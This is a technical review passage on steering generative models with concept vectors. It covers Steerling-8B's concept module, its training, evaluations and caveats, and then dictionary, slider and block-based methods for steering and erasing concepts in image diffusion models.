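3. The model keeps the 32 strongest labelled concepts and the 128 strongest discovered ones, and ignores the rest.
4. It multiplies each remaining strength by that concept's vector and adds up the results. This gives a labelled part k and a discovered part u.
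5. It computes the residual, e = h − k − u, and sends the sum k + u + e to the output layer.
6. The output layer takes the inner product of this sum with a vector W_y for each token y in the vocabulary. The result is the token's score, and higher scores mean higher probabilities.

The model uses one set of weights to detect the labelled concepts and another for their vectors in step 4, so readout directions and concept directions can differ here too.

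### What one concept adds to a token's score

Because the last step is linear, each token's score splits into one term per concept plus one for the residual. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, give the contribution of concept i to the score of token y as

C(i, y) = s_i (v_i·W_y)

where s_i is the concept's strength and v_i is its vector.

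As an invented example in two dimensions, suppose the labelled concept "tenancy law" has the vector (3, −1) and strength 0.4. A discovered concept has the vector (1, 2) and strength 0.5, and the residual is (0.2, 0.1). The output vectors are (2, 0) for "tenant" and (0, 2) for "you". The score of "tenant" is then

0.4 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 = 3.8

and the score of "you" is 0.4 × (−2) + 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 = 1.4. The table shows what happens when a user edits "tenancy law" and leaves everything else alone. The last column treats these two tokens as the whole vocabulary.

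| Edit to "tenancy law" | Score of "tenant" | Score of "you" | Probability of "tenant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 1.4 | 92% |
| Raise its strength to 0.9 | 6.8 | 0.4 | 99.8% |
| Set its strength to 0 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 31% |
| Remove only its positive contributions | 1.4 | 1.4 | 50% |

Setting the strength of "tenancy law" to zero makes "you" more likely, because the concept had been lowering that word's score. The same thing happened in Steerling-8B when Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing: unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. Their suppression method therefore subtracts only the positive contributions, as in the last row.

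The edit also has to keep the residual at its old value. The residual is what remains of h after subtracting the concepts, so if the model recomputed it after the edit, the new residual would cancel the edit exactly. Jørgensen and Hansen's clamping method holds the reconstruction error fixed in the same way.

In Guide Labs' released software, *Steerling*, a user looks up a concept's number in a table of descriptions, then enters a positive value to strengthen the concept or a negative value to suppress it.

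### 135,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions

Madsen and colleagues write that the concept module "sidesteps superposition by construction" because each concept has its own learned vector. This avoids having to search for the vectors after training, but it doesn't make them independent. At least 29,636 of the 33,732 labelled vectors must be weighted sums of the others, and pushing along one can still shift the readings of others that overlap with it.

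The discovered concepts are far more crowded, with about 395 for each dimension. To save memory, Madsen and colleagues built all 101,196 of their vectors from the same 256 vectors, using different weights for each concept. The discovered vectors therefore span at most 256 dimensions, and any push along a discovered concept, or a mixture of them, is also a weighted sum of those 256 vectors.

They tested this restriction on a smaller model with about 1.5 billion parameters. It made no clear difference to language performance, but the share of the prediction they attribute to concepts fell from about 90% to 80%. For the 8B model, the restriction makes the table of discovered vectors about 15 times smaller.

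Concept strengths in Steerling-8B can't be negative during ordinary generation, but as we saw, that rule can account for at most twice as many vectors as the model has dimensions, or 8,192 of the 134,928.

### Where the concepts came from

The size comes mainly from how Madsen and colleagues divided up a large collection of text. They built the labelled library, which they call Atlas, before training the model:

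1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks and had a language model tag each chunk. For example, it gave one passage about a Pokémon game tags such as "gaming" and "informational-guide". This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. They sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning and discarded about 17,000 that didn't hold together.
3. A language model named the remaining clusters, and they merged near-duplicates until just over 33,000 concepts remained.
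4. They trained a smaller model to recognise the concepts, then used it to label 11 billion chunks of training text.

The final library has about 33,606 concepts for content and 126 for tone, references to demographic groups and matters relevant to alignment. Science accounts for 38% of the library, reflecting the mix of documents. The total of 33,732 depends on the researchers' settings for clustering and merging, just as the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary depends on its settings, and neither number measures how many concepts a model stores. The number of discovered concepts is simply three times the number of labelled ones.

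Madsen and colleagues also checked whether people recognise the labelled concepts. Annotators saw only the words most typical of texts with a given concept. They said the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and found them incoherent or noisy in 17%. For 34 concepts, annotators then rated possible names without knowing where the names came from. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators and 2.08 to 2.72 for the names of similar but wrong concepts. The library's names therefore describe the texts well, but this study didn't test whether they also describe the model's vectors.

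The discovered concepts got their names after training, from the tokens their vectors promote most. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples such as British spellings, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. Most discovered concepts scored between 0.20 and 0.30 on a measure of coherence computed from the model's own vectors, while most labelled ones scored between 0.35 and 0.45. But a language model rated the two groups about equally clear and useful.

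### Training the concepts with the model

Madsen and colleagues trained the model and its concepts together, using four losses:

- The language loss penalises wrong predictions of masked tokens.
- The concept loss penalises disagreement with the labels.
- The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to rebuild what is left of h after subtracting the vectors of the correct labelled concepts.
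- The independence loss discourages the discovered part from varying together with the labelled part, so that the two carry different information.

The labels give the concepts in a chunk but not the tokens that express them. The concept loss therefore combines a concept's strengths on the chunk's masked tokens into one probability:

1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)…

With strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, this is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64. A single strong token brings it close to 1.

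The language loss can also distort a labelled concept. The strength of "sports" might come to carry information about gender as well if that helps prediction, a problem called concept leakage. To limit this, Madsen and colleagues replaced the predicted strengths with the correct labels during training. They did this for all of the strengths at first, then half, and finally none, because correct labels aren't available when the model is in use.

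They also randomly left out the residual during training, at first 10% of the time and later 30%, so that the model couldn't rely on it too heavily.

### How well the steering works

In the main evaluations, Madsen and colleagues steer inside the transformer, before the concept module. They scale a concept's vector to length 1, multiply it by a chosen strength and add it to the activation of every masked token, at every layer from a chosen one onwards. This is ordinary steering by addition, except that the direction comes from the model's own training. They set the strength so that the largest direct effect on any token's score is the same for every concept.

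The test covered 72 randomly chosen labelled concepts. The model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens, and a language model rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for the quality of the text.

| Model | Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | None | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After pretraining | Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
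| After pretraining | Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After further training | Steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After pretraining, steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting but produced worse text. For about a third of the concepts, steering at any strength failed to activate the model's own detector for that concept. Madsen and colleagues think this is because the model was never steered this way during pretraining.

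The further training, on 150 billion tokens, therefore included four short phases in which the researchers added a concept's vector and trained the model to detect that concept and to favour words typical of it. A smaller experiment suggests that these phases help, since the harmonic mean was 1.189 with them and 1.088 without. Scores on tests of general ability hardly changed.

With this practice, steering scored about as well as prompting had on the earlier version of the model. Prompting might also have improved after further training, but the table doesn't include that result.

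The harmonic means in the table are also on the high side, because each is calculated from the average ratings for concept and quality. If half the texts scored 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and the other half the reverse, both averages and their harmonic mean would be 1, even though every text failed on one rating. Calculating the harmonic mean for each text and then averaging gives 0.963 for the final model instead of 1.148. Even this score isn't comparable with the AxBench scores in the previous section, which also included a rating for following instructions.

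In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) ran a larger test with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. Steering raised the average concept rating from 0.015 to 0.783 but lowered the quality rating from 1.633 to 1.371. In one demonstration, the unsteered model wrote about installing a game on a Mac when given the prompt "Things to know before you start", and adding different concepts changed the subject of the text.

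A random sample is a fairer test of a whole bank than the 50 best entries per forum that Jørgensen and Hansen kept from their dictionaries. But neither evaluation compares the built-in vectors with difference-of-means vectors for the same concepts, so we don't know whether building the vectors into the model makes them better for steering than fitting them afterwards.

### What the bank costs

The concept module accounts for about 4% of the model's parameters. Most of the module's parameters belong to the labelled concepts, which use about 276 million in all. Each labelled concept has 4,096 numbers for detection and another 4,096 for its vector. With the same library, the module would make up about 89% of a model whose other layers had 10 million parameters, and less than 1% of the largest models.

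The effect on performance is harder to isolate. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, compared with 48.2% for Llama 2 7B and 60.0% for Llama 3 8B. But the comparison models had different training data and, Madsen and colleagues estimate, used 2 to 16 times as much computation for training.

Comparisons of models with and without the concept module are more informative. Ismail and colleagues trained matched pairs at three sizes, for both diffusion and ordinary left-to-right language models. Average accuracy on five tests was almost the same within each pair. Madsen and colleagues later trained models over a thousandfold range of computation and concluded that the module has a small effect that doesn't grow with scale. They didn't report a matched 8B model without it, so its exact effect at that size is unknown.

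### How much of a prediction goes through the concepts

For each predicted token, Madsen and colleagues take the contributions of the labelled part, the discovered part and the residual, ignoring their signs, and calculate the share that comes from the first two. This share averaged 85.1% after pretraining, 87.6% after further training and 89.3% in a later version that follows instructions.

These figures combine the labelled and discovered concepts, so they don't show how much of a prediction people can explain with the labels. The combined share could in principle be high even if the labelled concepts contributed little, because the reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to fill in whatever the labelled ones leave out.

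Ignoring the signs can also make the concepts look more important than they are. Suppose the labelled part adds 10 to a token's score, the discovered part subtracts 9 and the residual adds 1. The concepts' share is then 19/20, or 95%, but together they add only 1 to the final score of 2, the same as the residual.

Removing the residual is a more direct test. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), which announced the model, reports that this changed the model's scores only slightly on several tests of ability. The concepts can therefore provide most of what the model needs for those tests without the residual.

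Training a model with no residual at all worked less well. In the 1.5-billion-parameter experiments, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, levelled off at about 31% without a residual and 36% with one. The larger model may have performed better without a residual because it had one for most of its training and was also trained to work without it.

### Do the labels describe what the model is doing?

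A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, argues that training a model's concept strengths to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. For example, the model might learn to switch on "tenancy law" whenever the text is about renting, without using that concept to produce its output.

Madsen and colleagues ask separately whether the concepts affect the output and whether the labels describe the concepts correctly. On the first question, they point out that the output scores are calculated from the concepts, so the formula predicts exactly how changing a concept's strength will change the scores.

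The exact formula is weaker evidence than it seems, because the residual always makes the three parts add up to h. The scores would split just as exactly if the concepts were meaningless. The experiments are more persuasive, because removing the residual did little harm and adding a concept's vector usually changed the text.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) adds an experiment on harmful requests. Suppressing selected concepts and copying in the pattern of concept strengths from the reply "I cannot help with that" reduced the rate of harmful answers from 80% to 29%. This shows that the strengths affect the output, but copying the whole pattern for a refusal gives little evidence about whether each label is correct. The reported results also don't cover harmless requests, which the edited model might refuse too.

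The evidence about the labels themselves is better. Guide Labs reports that, given one text with a labelled concept and one without, the model gives the first a higher reading for that concept 96.2% of the time. Another language model compared each label with the tokens that its vector promotes most and rated the match 3.77 out of 5 on average. In the steering tests, raters looked for the labelled concept in the text, so a vector with the wrong label would have scored badly.

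However, good predictions don't guarantee good labels. When Madsen and colleagues stopped substituting the correct labels during pretraining in one of their smaller experiments, the model predicted text just as well, but the rating for how well labels matched vectors levelled off at about 2.6 instead of 3.7.

The concept module also comes after all 32 transformer layers. Those layers could determine the word "tenant" first and then produce an activation in which "tenancy law" is strong. The concept would still contribute to the score of "tenant", but it wouldn't explain why the model produced that word. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and don't claim that people can understand the whole model. The limit matters less for steering, because a user only needs changing the concept to have the right effect.

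### Would a smaller bank work as well?

Madsen and colleagues report one comparison of bank sizes, in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They kept the same labelled concepts and raised the number of discovered concepts from three to five times the number of labelled ones, which increased the bank from 134,928 entries to 202,392. The larger bank did not measurably improve language performance, the concepts' share of the prediction or the match between labels and vectors. They didn't try fewer discovered concepts or a shorter list of labelled ones, and they didn't measure steering in this comparison.

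The discovered concepts may help the model predict text without relying on the residual, but a user who wants text about tenancy law needs only the vector for tenancy law.

The labelled library exceeds the model's width only because its list of concepts is so long, as with the 16,000 directions that Wu and colleagues released. A publisher that wanted to control 200 subjects could use 200 of the same vectors. Testing whether the other entries make those 200 work better would require training matched models with banks of different sizes, some smaller than the width, and steering them all towards the same concepts.

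Even this library is a fixed list. A user can combine entries by adding their vectors, or look for a suitable discovered concept, but a request that neither method covers still needs a new direction.

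## Image generation: large dictionaries, small subspaces and sliders

Researchers have trained dictionaries for image models with many times more concept directions than the models have dimensions. A typical edit still uses one direction or a small group of them, and the rest of the dictionary serves mainly as a pool to search for suitable ones. With image models, the user must also choose which part of the picture to change and when during generation to change it.

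### Where to steer an image model

Most text-to-image models are diffusion models. A text encoder turns the prompt into a text embedding, a list of vectors, one per token. A second network, the denoising network, starts from random noise and uses the text embedding to remove some of the noise at each step until an image remains.

People can steer either part. Changing the text embedding works much like changing the prompt. It affects the whole image at every step, so it offers no direct way to pick out a region. An edit inside the denoising network has a place and a time as well as a direction. For patch p at step t, it has the form

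h′(p, t) = h(p, t) + α(p, t) v

The user chooses the direction v and a strength for each patch and step. "One direction" therefore usually means one vector repeated at many patches. SDXL Turbo's grid of 256 patches holds 327,680 numbers, but one direction and a mask specify an edit to the whole grid with 1,280 numbers for v and 256 for the mask. With a single direction, the user can move apples in an image by raising "apple" in one corner and lowering it elsewhere.

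A mask also limits side effects by applying the steering vector only to the chosen part of the image, even if overlapping readouts prevent any vector from being perfectly selective. The rest of the image can still change somewhat, because later layers pass information between patches.

Activations change as the model removes noise, so a direction that works at the first step may not work at the last. One control may therefore need several stored vectors for different steps, just as the Assistant Axis needed one for each layer.

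### Layout early, style later

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, studied how concepts develop as Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates an image in 50 steps. They trained separate sparse autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of generation and for three blocks of the network. To label the entries, they used vision models to find objects in generated images and checked which entries were active on the same patches.

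The active entries already contained the rough layout at the first step, when the model's own estimate of the final image showed nothing recognisable. Tinaz and colleagues used these entries to predict where each object in the prompt would end up. At that step, the overlap between predicted and actual regions averaged about 0.26, measured as shared area divided by combined area. It rose until the middle of the process and then levelled off.

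They then tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the image. Inside that quarter they added the sum of all entries labelled with the object, and outside it they subtracted the same sum. To change the style, they added a single entry, such as one for a cartoon look, at every patch.

| Steps edited | Moving an object | Changing the style |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Worked | Changed the layout without producing the style |
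| Middle | Failed and distorted the image | Worked and kept the layout |
| Final | Changed only small details | Changed only fine texture |

In one middle-stage test, raising "book" in the top-left quarter turned a teacup there into a book. The large book that filled most of the scene stayed where it was.

These tests covered only three objects and three style entries in one model, but they show that a badly timed edit can look like a shortage of directions. Adding the cartoon entry only at the final steps has almost no effect at any strength, so someone who tried only that might conclude that style needs more directions, when the edit actually needs to come earlier.

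The early edits also had to be strong. Tinaz and colleagues suspect this is because some connections carry information around the edited block. The model also runs each step a second time without the prompt and combines the two results, which may dilute the edit further.

### Steering through the text embedding

In *Concept Steerers*, Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025) trained their dictionaries on text embeddings. Many image models share the same few text encoders, so one dictionary can serve several models.

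| Model and purpose | Width | Entries | Multiple of the width | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, removing unsafe content | 768 | 3,072 | 4 | 32 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, changing style | 768 | 49,152 | 64 | 64 |
| SDXL Turbo, changing style | 2,048 | 32,768 | 16 | 64 |

The two dictionaries for Stable Diffusion differ in size by a factor of 16, although they describe the same text encoder. Kim and Ghadiyaram chose the sizes by testing performance on each task and the stability of training.

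To steer, a user types a phrase for the concept. The sparse autoencoder encodes the phrase's embedding x_C as a list z_C of a few active entries, and the edit is

x′ = x + λW_dec z_C

where x is the embedding of the prompt and a negative λ removes the concept.

Any benefit from the dictionary must come from what its sparse reconstruction of x_C leaves out or changes. If the dictionary rebuilt x_C perfectly, W_dec z_C would equal x_C minus a fixed offset, and the edit would amount to adding or subtracting the phrase's own embedding, which requires no dictionary.

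The method worked well with the smallest of the dictionaries. On a set of prompts that often lead to inappropriate images, it cut the rate of nudity from 17.8% to 0.36%. On four sets of prompts designed to get around safety measures, it cut their average success rate from 87% to 4.3%. The best competing method that didn't change the model's weights reached 5.8%, while one that retrained the model reached 1.7%. On ordinary prompts, a score for how well images matched the text fell slightly, from 31.3 to 30.8.

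This approach comes close to open-ended control because it computes a vector for whatever phrase the user types. But Kim and Ghadiyaram trained the dictionary on prompts containing the kinds of concept they wanted to control, so it may reconstruct unfamiliar phrases poorly.

### Finding one entry among thousands

A large dictionary can have few active entries. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, trained dictionaries on FLUX.1, an image model with 12 billion parameters. In their first attempts, more than 99% of the entries never became active, but the remaining entries, fewer than 1,000, could explain over 60% of the variance.

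Many entries went unused because the activations vary mostly along a few dozen principal components. Suppose one component has a variance of 99 and another a variance of 1. A dictionary that ignores the second component loses only 1% of the total variance, so using entries to represent it would barely reduce the training error. When Shabalin and colleagues rescaled all the components to have equal variance, the share of unused entries fell below 30%.

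As with the personality traits, the directions of highest variance in FLUX need not be the ones that control what a user cares about, so a few dozen directions may not be enough to steer it. Shabalin and colleagues suggest that the large components may encode the position of each patch or the noise itself, neither of which is much use for changing an object in the image, such as a hat.

The main dictionary had 64,000 entries for a layer about halfway through the model. Adding one entry often had the effect suggested by the images that activated it most, but only when the prompt was already related. For example, an entry for anime style changed the image for "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Steering at all seven steps caused visible artifacts, so the examples use steering at only the first five. Negative steering sometimes worked, but removed only small details.

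In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested single entries more systematically. They trained 150 dictionaries on two image generators with a width of 1,152. Each dictionary had 18,432 entries, 16 times the width. One of them explained 99.97% of the variance with only 1.5% of its entries, or about 280. That dictionary was over-complete by design, but it used fewer entries than the model has dimensions.

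To find an entry without labelling all of them, Xu and colleagues collected the 64 image patches that activated each entry most strongly. They used a separate model, which places images and text in a shared space, to turn the patches into one average vector per entry. A search for "red dress" can then find the entry whose patches best match that phrase. This often finds an entry for dresses in general, so a second method subtracts the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress" before searching.

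The test covered 100 changes of colour, material, texture, appearance or shape, each in ten contexts, for a total of 1,000 cases. Xu and colleagues added the chosen entry's direction inside a mask at every step, scaled to the typical size of the activations at that step. For comparison, they generated an image from a rewritten prompt and steered with the difference between its activations and the original image's. This paired difference has an unfair advantage because it requires an image that already shows the desired change.

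The table shows how much of the paired difference's improvement a single entry achieved, measured by how well the edited region matched the request.

| Generator | Best dictionary | Average of 15 dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 86% | 79% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 78% | 69% |
| SANA | 86% | 82% |

The SANA results used dictionaries trained on SANA-Sprint, a faster version of the same model, so the directions transferred to SANA. All the results somewhat overstate performance, because Xu and colleagues picked the best steering strength for each case after seeing the scores.

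Subtracting the general word helped in all 45 comparisons and raised the average improvement on SANA-Sprint by 40%. When few dictionary entries were in use, a change in training that activated more of them usually improved steering. But dictionaries that already had more than 12,000 usable entries did not consistently benefit from more.

Even if each of the 1,000 cases had used a different entry, the number of entries used would have been below the model's 1,152 dimensions. The 18,432 entries made it possible to find a direction from a few words, but the edits didn't need that many directions.

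### Removing weak entries and adding missing concepts

A dictionary may have no entry for the concept a user wants. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) examines a dictionary of 65,536 entries for an image encoder with 1,024 dimensions. An image encoder turns a picture into vectors that other models can use to describe the picture or generate a new one from it.

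They scored every entry on how well it matched a named concept and how reliably activating it produced that concept in a model's description of a blank image. Only 18.8% of the entries were above average on both scores, but that was still 12,348 entries, about 12 for each dimension. Another 36.3% were below average on both.

Despite its size, the dictionary had no matching entry for many concepts. It covered 96% of a list of 1,197 visual concepts, but only 28% of 20,000 common English words. The second figure is low partly because many of those words have no obvious visual form. But the dictionary also missed 27% and 45% of the concepts on two lists related to its own training images.

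Kulkarni and colleagues kept the 30,000 entries with the best combined scores and trained new entries for the missing concepts on the user's list. The table gives the average steering scores for text descriptions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Entries | Steering score |
|---|---|
| Original dictionary | 0.198 |
| Removed entries | 0.144 |
| Retained entries | 0.263 |
| New entries for named concepts | 0.231 |
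| Final dictionary | 0.261 |

The average improved only because weak entries were removed. The new entries steer slightly less well than the retained ones, but they cover concepts that a user asked for and couldn't otherwise reach. For image generation, the steering score rose by only 2.1%.

The final bank is less than half the size of the original dictionary and works better for steering, but it is still far larger than the encoder's width.

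A large dictionary can also be useful without steering, because a long list of concepts helps in surveying what a model generates too rarely or too often. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues used one with 32,000 entries to compare real photographs with images that four generators made from the same captions (*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). Bird feeders and DVD discs were among the concepts that appeared too rarely in the generated images, while palm trees appeared too often.

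### Principal directions and sliders

Before dictionaries became popular, people mostly controlled image models with small sets of directions. In 2020, GANSpace applied principal component analysis to generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image model that turns a random vector into an image in a single pass. Moving along one of the leading directions could change the viewpoint, the lighting or a person's apparent age.

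GANSpace could also apply a direction at only some of the network's layers, so one direction could provide several controls. The set of directions was not over-complete because it came from principal component analysis.

Concept Sliders (2023) brought a similar kind of control to diffusion models by changing the weights. Each slider is a small trained update for one attribute, and Xu and colleagues note that a user can vary its strength continuously. The update is low-rank, which ties it closely to steering with a few directions. In the simplest case, rank one, a layer that used to compute Wx computes

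Wx + αb(a·x)

where α is the position of the slider. The update always pushes along b, and the amount depends on the inner product of the input with a. So b acts as a concept direction and a as a readout direction. An update of rank r can push along at most r directions at that layer, and a slider that changes several layers has its own set for each.

Each new attribute requires training a new slider. SliderSpace (2025) instead finds a set of sliders from the variety of images a model produces for one prompt, so nobody has to name the attributes first. Kim and Ghadiyaram object that updates of this type can take millions of parameters per concept and slow down generation. A large dictionary, by contrast, takes a lot of compute to train once, but each additional edit then takes little if a suitable entry exists.

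### When erasing a concept damages the image

Strengthening a concept has been easier than removing one. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tested four dictionary methods for erasing objects such as horses from generated images. SAeUron, SAEmnesia and G-SAE used Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the fourth method used the SDXL Turbo dictionary of Surkov and colleagues.

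SAeUron and SAEmnesia multiply the object's entries by a negative number wherever those entries are unusually active. If an entry has a strength of 3 and the total multiplier is −10, the new strength is −30, so the activation moves 33 units along the entry's direction. Setting the entry to zero would move it only 3 units. These two methods also replace the activation with the dictionary's reconstruction, without adding back the reconstruction error. The other two methods keep the original activation and subtract a fixed amount of the entry's direction at the patches that contain the object.

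All four pushed activations outside their normal range. With typical settings, between 19% and 84% of individual values fell outside the original distribution. Activations that normally had a length of about 100 sometimes reached 1,000.

Cassano and colleagues then used the same entries only as detectors. Wherever an entry for the object was active, they replaced the activation of that patch and its neighbours with one from a random object-free patch of the same image. The table compares the two approaches. An object counts as erased if a classifier no longer recognises it.

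| Dictionary | Artifacts, steering | Artifacts, replacement | Erased, steering | Erased, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 57% | 16% | 87% | 85% |
| SAEmnesia | 50% | 16% | 95% | 91% |
| G-SAE | 43% | 23% | 78% | 94% |
| SDXL Turbo | 61% | 8% | 14% | 14% |

Only 1 to 2% of unedited images had artifacts. A vision-language model judged the images, and it seems to have undercounted artifacts in the steered ones. In a smaller test with 18 people, a majority saw artifacts in 91% of the SAEmnesia images, compared with the model's 40%. The classifier may also overstate how well steering works, since a ruined image of a horse can count as a successful erasure.

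Replacement hardly reduced the artifacts in SAeUron's images for dogs and didn't reduce them at all for humans. In SDXL Turbo, neither approach erased many objects.

The replacement method needs readout directions to find the object but no concept directions, because the new activations come from elsewhere in the image. This may be why it suits erasure. Activations taken from a patch of grass specify what should fill the space where a horse was, which subtracting "horse" doesn't do.

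The experiment doesn't show that the entries' directions are wrong, because the strengths were very large. Weaker edits caused less damage but left the horse partly visible. Still, like the linear classifiers in AxBench, the entries were good for detection but not for steering.

Kim and Ghadiyaram removed concepts more successfully by subtracting from the text embedding. The denoising network then generates the whole image guided by the changed embedding, instead of repairing a few altered patches. But they removed nudity rather than animals and used different measures, so the results aren't directly comparable.

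### Concepts as small groups of directions

A third option lies between one direction per concept and a long list of separate entries. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) divide the dictionary into blocks of b directions and treat each block as one concept. The training method switches whole blocks on or off, but within an active block each direction's strength can take any value, including a negative one. The overall size of these strengths shows how strongly the concept is present, and their proportions show which version of it appears. For instance, a block for rabbit faces distinguished the nose from the eyes.

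An ordinary sparse autoencoder tends to split such a concept into many entries, as happens with the days of the week in language models. Reconstruction accuracy alone can't determine how large a block should be, because larger blocks always rebuild the activations more accurately. Fel and colleagues instead calculate how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy. The total includes the bits needed to record which blocks are active, their strengths and the remaining error, plus a share of the bits needed to store the dictionary.

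Blocks save the most on the first item, the list of active directions. Suppose a dictionary has 32,768 directions and 64 of them are active. Listing the active ones takes about 664 bits. If the same directions form 8,192 blocks of four and 16 blocks are active, listing the active blocks takes about 164 bits. However, the description must then include all four strengths in every active block, even if a concept needs only one.

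The shortest descriptions came from blocks of two to four directions. When Fel and colleagues allowed 16 directions per block, the blocks effectively used about three on average. These measurements come from DINOv3, which analyses images rather than generating them, so the best block size for a generator could be different. Some concepts also need more dimensions. In an older image classifier, a block representing the orientation of curves needed about six to account for 89% of its variation.

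Fel and colleagues also trained blocks of 16 directions on the image generator SDXL. When they prompted it for a pretzel and set the pretzel block to different values taken from real activations, it produced different kinds of pretzel. They did the same for hats, men and coffee. Nearby values generally gave similar images, but no single direction within a block had an obvious meaning. They present these results as examples and don't report how often the method succeeds or compare it with steering by single entries.

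Giving each concept a block of b directions makes it easier to separate two requests that sound alike. Making an image more pretzel-like may take one direction, while choosing among pretzels takes several. A fixed list of K concepts then needs about K × b directions, so the total exceeds the model's width with fewer concepts. With three directions per concept and a width of 1,280, a bank becomes over-complete at 427 concepts instead of 1,281.
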